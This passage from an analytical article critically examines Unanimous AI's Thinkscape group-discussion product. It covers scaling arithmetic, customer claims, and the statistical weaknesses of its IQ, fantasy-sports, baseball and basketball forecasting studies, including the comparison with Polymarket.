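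A rough calculation, not taken from the company's papers, suggests that spreading one idea through a huge group is the easy part. If the number of rooms an idea has reached doubles every minute, the idea reaches 47 rooms within six minutes and 5,000 rooms, or 25,000 people, within 13.

Each idea has to compete with all the others for time. If each room receives one outside point a minute, a 45-minute session with *n* rooms allows 45 × *n* deliveries. An idea needs *n* − 1 deliveries to reach every room, so at most about 45 ideas can reach everyone, whether the group has 200 people or 25,000. But the number of ideas grows with the number of rooms. The 81 voters produced about 27 reasons per room in six minutes, and at that rate 5,000 rooms would produce over 130,000, though many would be repeats.

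Agents can loosen this limit by putting several points in one message or posting more often, but then people have more to read and less time for each other, which is the problem CSI is meant to solve. A very large session could still be useful, since the software processes every room's messages and can count everyone's views at the end. But it would be more like thousands of small conversations than one large one, with a few dozen shared ideas chosen by the matching engine.

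### Use by outside organisations

Unanimous AI has paying customers but offers little evidence of how they benefited from the product. In an August 2025 press release, the company announced a contract of up to $1 million from AFWERX, the US Air Force's innovation arm, to build Hyperchat AI into Microsoft Teams for groups of 20 to 250. It also listed the Department of Energy, the United Nations, hedge funds and major-league sports teams as customers. That list covers both Thinkscape and the older Swarm product, so it doesn't show which customers used CSI. The Air Force contract shows real interest, but it pays for software development and isn't evidence that the method works.

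Unanimous AI's public sessions have been modest in size. Its *Thinkscape* blog page lists a 2026 Oscars forecast by 35 film fans and a debate about Super Bowl adverts among 100 viewers, and the sales page for its team product features a video of 90 people brainstorming.

The World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025) describes a July 2025 session at the UN climate campus in Bonn, where climate negotiators from nine African countries used AI tools from a start-up called ComplexChaos, not Thinkscape. ComplexChaos's founders wrote the article and mention Thinkscape only in a list of other organisations working on similar ideas. The benefits they claim, including a 60% cut in coordination time, are for their own product.

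## Accuracy: the IQ test and the sports forecasts

CSI groups scored much higher on an IQ test than the typical person working alone, and did somewhat better at picking fantasy sports teams. Unanimous AI also says the groups beat bookmakers and a large prediction market, but that evidence is much weaker and depends heavily on which games the researchers count.

### The IQ test

In the 2024 IQ study, Rosenberg and colleagues used Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a set of 36 visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a pattern with one image missing, and test-takers choose the missing image from eight options. Groups of about 35 people, in seven rooms of five, had up to four minutes per puzzle, and the software picked the answer with the strongest support in the chat. The groups got 80.5% right. A separate set of 35 people took the test alone as an online survey and averaged 45.7%, with a standard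 deviation of 18.6 points. Rosenberg and colleagues converted the groups' score into an IQ:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (80.5 − 45.7) / 18.6 = 128

An IQ of 100 normally means the average for the general population, but here it is the average of those 35 survey-takers, whom the researchers recruited through a commercial panel. The researchers removed people who seemed to be cheating or guessing at random, but the rest were paid to solve 36 puzzles alone and still had a reason to hurry. If they did worse than the public would have, the reported IQ of 128 is too high.

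None of the 35 survey-takers scored as high as the average group. That's a good result, though less striking than it sounds, because a score of 128 is at the 97th percentile, which only about one person in 35 should reach. It also doesn't show that any group beat its own best member, since the people in the groups never took the test alone. Rosenberg blurs this in his chapter by writing that the groups outperformed "the median individual in each group". In the same chapter, he sets a much higher bar for collective intelligence, which is to "outperform all participants" rather than just the median one.

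The researchers also simulated pooling answers without discussion. They drew survey-takers at random, sorted them into six imaginary rooms, took the most popular answer in each room, and then took the most popular of those. This scored 64.1%, or an IQ of 115. Discussion probably explains much of the 16-percentage-point gap, which is large (p = 0.008, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this big less than 1% of the time). Some of the gap may come from the two-stage vote, which is a slightly weak way to pool answers because a room that splits three to two counts as much as a unanimous one.

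The simulation can't show whether the agents helped, since its simulated rooms had neither agents nor discussion. Puzzles like these suit small-group discussion because someone who spots the pattern can point it out to the others. On the harder half of the test, survey-takers got 29.5% right and the CSI groups got 70.1%. If each person has a 29.5% chance of solving a puzzle, a room of five contains at least one solver 1 − 0.705⁵ = 83% of the time. The real figure would be somewhat lower, because puzzles vary in difficulty and some right answers are lucky guesses. Still, rooms of five without agents could get close to 70% if solvers usually persuaded the others.

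### Fantasy sports teams

In fantasy sports, contestants pick real players within a budget and score points according to how those players perform. Rosenberg and colleagues ran a fantasy football contest over 11 weeks of the 2023–24 American football season, with 25 to 30 fans each week. Each fan first filled five positions alone, choosing from five players for each position. The group then did the same task in Thinkscape, with four minutes per position.

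The groups' teams averaged 86.8 points, compared with 77.2 for the median individual (p = 0.020), and beat 66% of the individual teams, so about a third of the fans did better alone than the group did. The fans always worked alone first, so some of the group's advantage could have come from making a second attempt. Having the fans make a second attempt alone would have tested this.

Rosenberg and colleagues also compared the groups with a team made up of the most popular survey choice for each position. CSI beat this team easily (p < 0.001), but the survey team averaged only 74.2 points, less than the median individual. Choosing each position separately is a poor way to spend a shared budget, and in two of the 11 weeks the popular picks went over budget and the researchers had to replace a player. The player-by-player comparison is more impressive. The group and the survey chose different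 players 15 times, and the group's player scored more in 13 of those cases.

The fantasy baseball study, run over ten weeks in 2024 with groups of 25, had a similar result. According to its abstract, as reproduced by The Living Library, the groups outperformed 72% of individuals. Half the sessions included contributor agents, which didn't significantly raise the scores, although 85% of participants agreed that the agents' information had made their decisions stronger.

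Later accounts give slightly different figures. Rosenberg puts the groups at the 73rd percentile and the approval at 87%, and doesn't mention that half the sessions had no contributor agents. VentureBeat's *I asked an AI swarm to fill out a March Madness bracket* presents the 87% as the share who thought the "hyperchat structure" led to significantly better decisions, but the survey statement Rosenberg quotes was only about the contributor agents.

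### Baseball forecasts

In summer 2025, Schumann and colleagues asked groups of 20 to 25 paid baseball fans to forecast 59 games, with five minutes to discuss each. In the abstract, they report that the groups were right on 78% of their "high confidence" picks, while the betting odds implied 57%. There were 27 such picks, and 21 were right. In the other 32 games, the groups got 13 right, or 41%, while the odds implied 53%.

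Altogether, the groups got 34 of 59 games right, or 58%. The odds implied about 55% [(27 × 57 + 32 × 53) / 59 = 54.8], or roughly 32 games, so CSI finished less than two games ahead of the odds. A forecaster with no edge would do at least that well more than a third of the time.

The confidence measure may still help forecasters judge which picks to trust, since the gap between 78% and 41% is unlikely to be due to chance. The 1.5-run cut-off for high confidence is a natural choice because it matches the usual handicap in baseball betting, but the researchers don't say whether they chose it before seeing the results.

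Oddly, though, the groups did worse than a coin toss when they were unsure. Schumann and colleagues suggest that bettors could profit by backing the other team, because undecided fans tend to pick the favourite out of bias. Bad luck is a simpler explanation. Even if each low-confidence pick had the 53% chance of being right implied by the odds, the groups would get 13 or fewer right about one time in nine.

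A later experiment gives a rough idea of how well fans predict games without links between rooms. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* had separate rooms of four or five fans predict baseball games, and switched on a contributor agent in half the rooms for each game. Rooms without the agent picked the winner 60.0% of the time, compared with the 55.1% implied by the odds. Relative to the odds, they did at least as well as the linked groups of 20 to 25, though on different games.

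Rooms with the agent, which could search the internet without being asked, picked the winner 76.4% of the time. This is the company's best evidence that an AI agent can improve a group's forecasts, but this agent brought in outside facts rather than linking rooms. The result also covers only about 17 games, each forecast by several rooms, so a few upsets could change it a lot. When the rooms predicted whether total runs would be above or below the bookmaker's figure, those with the agent got 41.2% right and those without got 44.9%. The researchers think the fans knew too little about that kind of bet for extra facts to help. In the survey afterwards, 77% of participants thought their groups had made smarter forecasts with the agent.

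### Basketball forecasts and the choice of games

The 2026 basketball study was a harder test because the groups had to pick against the spread. Rosenberg and colleagues had groups of 25 to 30 fans discuss 56 games, and six of those discussions ended as toss-ups with no pick. The groups got 31 of the other 50 games right, or 62%. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 6% of the time (p = 0.059).

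That is promising, but 50 games is a small sample. The groups' true success rate could plausibly be between 48% and 74%. At standard betting odds, a bettor needs to win just over 52% of the time to break even, so that range includes both losing and highly profitable rates.

The 43 people who forecast at least 12 games averaged 52% accuracy in their solo predictions before each discussion, and the groups outperformed 36 of them. Rosenberg and colleagues don't report how often the majority of those solo predictions was right, although they had the data. If 27 people each have a 52% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 58% of the time. Real fans share many of the same mistakes, so a majority vote would probably do worse than that. But it might still have closed much of the gap between the individuals and the groups, and it's the obvious comparison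 for finding out whether the discussion helped.

The researchers then removed the 12 games with the least typing per person. In the remaining 38, the groups got 26 right, or 68.4%, which lowers the p-value to 0.017. That calculation treats the 38 games as if they had been the whole study. The cut-off, 43 characters per person per minute, came from the study's own data, so nobody could have known it until the sessions were over. The paper doesn't mention any advance plan to remove the quiet games.

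Choosing a filter after seeing the results makes chance findings look significant, because some of the many possible filters will happen to remove more wrong picks than right ones. Removing 12 of these 50 games at random would raise the accuracy to 68.4% or more about 9% of the time. A researcher who tried five unrelated filters, each no better than random, would have a 39% chance of finding at least one that worked this well. There is no evidence that Rosenberg and colleagues tried several, but the risk is the same if they chose a sensible-seeming filter after looking at the data.

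They chose this one because, they argue, accuracy comes from people testing each other's arguments, so a livelier debate should produce a better forecast. The earlier baseball study fit this for high-confidence picks, which were right in 14 of 16 games after above-average conversation and 7 of 11 after quieter conversation. The pattern was reversed for low-confidence picks, with 4 of 13 right after lively debates and 9 of 19 after quiet ones. Across all the games, accuracy was 62% after lively debates and 53% after quiet ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

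Schumann and colleagues explain the reversal by saying that if people argue hard and still can't agree, the game must be especially difficult to call. That makes sense, but it means that lively debate is a good sign only when the group ends up confident. The basketball study could have checked this, because its groups also showed their confidence by choosing a small or large stake. But Rosenberg and colleagues report no accuracy figures by confidence, so the baseball finding remains untested in basketball. Even if livelier debates do go with better forecasts, the debate may not be the cause, since fans might have more to say about teams they know well.

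### The comparison with Polymarket

Polymarket is an online prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if a particular event happens. A contract that pays $1 and costs 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. Unanimous AI announced in a June 2026 press release, *New Study* (2026), that Thinkscape had beaten Polymarket by 62% to 55% on the same 50 basketball games. In a blog post six days later, the company called this a "statistically significant margin".

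The paper does not support that. Its test of accuracy against Polymarket uses the 68.4% from the 38 livelier games, not the 62%, and even then gives p = 0.062, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The same test on all 50 games gives p ≈ 0.19. Rosenberg and colleagues do report one significant result involving Polymarket (p = 0.039), but it compares the profit from the groups' picks with the profit from betting on random teams at Polymarket's prices, so it doesn't show that the groups forecast better than the market.

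It's also unclear which games the market's figure covers. The paper reports 54.8% for the same 50 games, but 27 out of 50 is 54% and 28 out of 50 is 56%. The figure doesn't fit the 38 livelier games either. With 56 games or fewer, only 17 out of 31 and 23 out of 42 round to 54.8%. Perhaps Polymarket offered a matching bet on only some of the games, but the paper doesn't say so.

The biggest problem is how the researchers determined Polymarket's pick. They chose the team with more contracts, but a market's forecast is its price, not its trading volume. The paper says that 100 shares in the groups' chosen team cost roughly $49 to $51, which implies a chance of close to 50% for each team, as you'd expect when the spread is supposed to make the two sides equal. These games were effectively toss-ups on Polymarket, while the CSI groups could leave out their own six toss-ups.

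The prices also cast doubt on the company's explanation for its lead. Unanimous AI says that each trade in a market influences the next, which builds momentum and makes prices overshoot before they settle. Prices so close to 50 cents show little sign of overshooting in these games.

### Public predictions

Unanimous AI regularly publishes forecasts of famous events, some of which have come true. Unanimous AI (2024) had 64 baseball fans discuss the 2024 World Series in Thinkscape, and they correctly picked the Los Angeles Dodgers. The company also correctly picked the Philadelphia Eagles to win the 2025 Super Bowl, and a headline on its blog reads "accurately predicts the 2025 Oscars". For the 2026 Super Bowl, 40 fans forecast the winner and a set of side bets. Unanimous AI reported that the group in that summer's debate between people and AI agents chose Spain to win the World Cup. Random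 guessing would pick the winners of two finals one time in four. A complete list of forecasts, including the misses and the odds at the time, would be much better evidence than a few famous successes.

### Comparison with AI forecasters

Unanimous AI also says that groups using Hyperchat AI "consistently outperform" individual AI models. But none of the sports studies included an AI forecaster, and the gumball study included only one AI answer, from GPT-4 in 2023.

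AI systems are now a serious alternative for this kind of forecasting. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had three small, cheap language models from different companies forecast 44 outcomes at the 2026 World Cup. Each model first gave its own probability. The models then discussed the question in groups of three until they agreed, and the researchers averaged the answers of four groups. They scored both these forecasts and Polymarket's prices by how far the probabilities were from what happened.

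The AI groups were about as accurate as Polymarket, even though the models couldn't search for news and their training data ended at least four months before the tournament draw. Discussion helped, since the groups' average was closer to the truth than the average of the models' separate forecasts in 31 of the 44 cases. But one of the three models, from Google, was more accurate alone than the groups. The researchers point out that nobody could have known this in advance, because it had been the weakest model at two of their other tasks.

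This study involved no people and did not link its groups, so it did not test CSI. Picking World Cup winners is also easier than picking against the spread, so the two studies' scores can't be compared directly. The study does suggest that Unanimous AI should compare its groups with AI forecasters on the same games, particularly now that the company is adding AI agents as participants in its discussions. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also found that discussion among three copies of the same model brought no improvement on two other tasks. Several agents running on one model may therefore contribute less than one would expect from their number.

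All the accuracy results for CSI come from Unanimous AI and its co-authors, but an outside team could repeat the basketball study fairly cheaply if the company gave it access to Thinkscape. Participants earned about $6.50 for a session of four games. If the groups' true accuracy is 62%, about 100 new games would probably be enough to confirm that they beat a coin toss, and participants' fees would total less than $5,000. If it is 55%, which would still be excellent for a sports bettor, the team would need about 600 games.
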